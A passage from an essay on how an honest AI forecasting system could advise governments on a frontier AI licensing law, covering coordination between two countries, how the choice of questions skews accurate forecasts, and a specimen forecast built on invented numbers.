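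She can avoid choosing between the two by publishing the risk for every combination of the two countries' decisions. Both governments would then see that they are better off if both adopt the law, and they could negotiate a treaty. Voting in turn would also work. If one country adopts the law first and the other sees the result, the second gains 15 points and loses 10 by adopting it too, so the correct answer to the first country's question is 15%. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate domestically first and then invite China to match it. They report that he also thinks slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress, which relies heavily on it.

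Countries that consult the same predictor also share her mistakes. If she overestimates what licensing achieves, they may all adopt the same weak law, and none of them will be able to learn from another's experience that something else works better.

### Who chooses the questions

A government can also get the advice it wants from an honest predictor by choosing the questions. Suppose the licensing law mostly delays incidents. The risk of an incident by 2029 is 22.5% with the law and 35% without it, but by 2035 it is 50% with the law and 55% without it. The law's supporters ask about 2029, and on that forecast the law is worth passing if an incident costs more than $80 billion. Its opponents ask about 2035, which raises the threshold to $200 billion. If an incident costs $100 billion, the 2029 forecast favours passing the law and the 2035 forecast favours rejecting it, although both are accurate.

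The choice of outcome has the same effect. A forecast of serious incidents leaves out privacy, competition and military strength, and legislators may give less weight to outcomes without a number. The choice of alternatives also has this effect, since a costly law looks better when compared with no law than with a cheap cap on computing power. Training a predictor to be honest can't prevent any of this. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to the predictor's own misalignment and exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor.

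Legislatures already have a partial remedy in their hearings, where both parties call witnesses. Supporters and opponents of a bill could each add outcomes, dates and alternatives to the list of questions before anyone sees an answer, and the legislature could publish every answer.

### A specimen answer

An answer that a legislature could use for the licensing law would have to give the law's effect as well as the risk in each branch. The risk with the law could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, depending on the danger, and the risk without it from 10% to 60%. These ranges overlap, so a reader might conclude that the law may not help. But the same uncertainty about danger moves both figures together, and the law lowers the risk at either level. With the invented numbers, the answer could read:

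> This forecast is for the legislature, which votes on the frontier AI licensing bill on 1 March 2027. It does not predict whether the bill will pass. It concerns the text of 12 January 2027, which would take effect on 1 July 2027. The regulator would have the staff and budget that the bill provides, and could block the training or release of an unlicensed model. "If the bill passes" means that the vote goes in its favour and everything before the vote stays the same, including how dangerous AI models are and what other governments have decided, so the bill's passage is not a sign of danger. The risk of a serious AI incident between the vote and 2029 is 22.5% if the bill passes and 35% if it fails. If AI turns out to be less dangerous, the figures are 5% and 10%, and if more dangerous, 40% and 60%. The bill lowers the risk by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 12.5 on average. If it passes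 by a single vote, the average reduction is 7.5 points. On the average figures, the bill is worth passing if it costs less than one-eighth as much as a serious incident, leaving out any effect on privacy, competition or incidents after 2029. These figures assume that nobody outside the legislature reacts to this forecast. If companies take extra precautions after reading it, the risk with the law could fall to about 20.5%. If a rival government responds by subsidising its own developers, it could rise to 27.5%.
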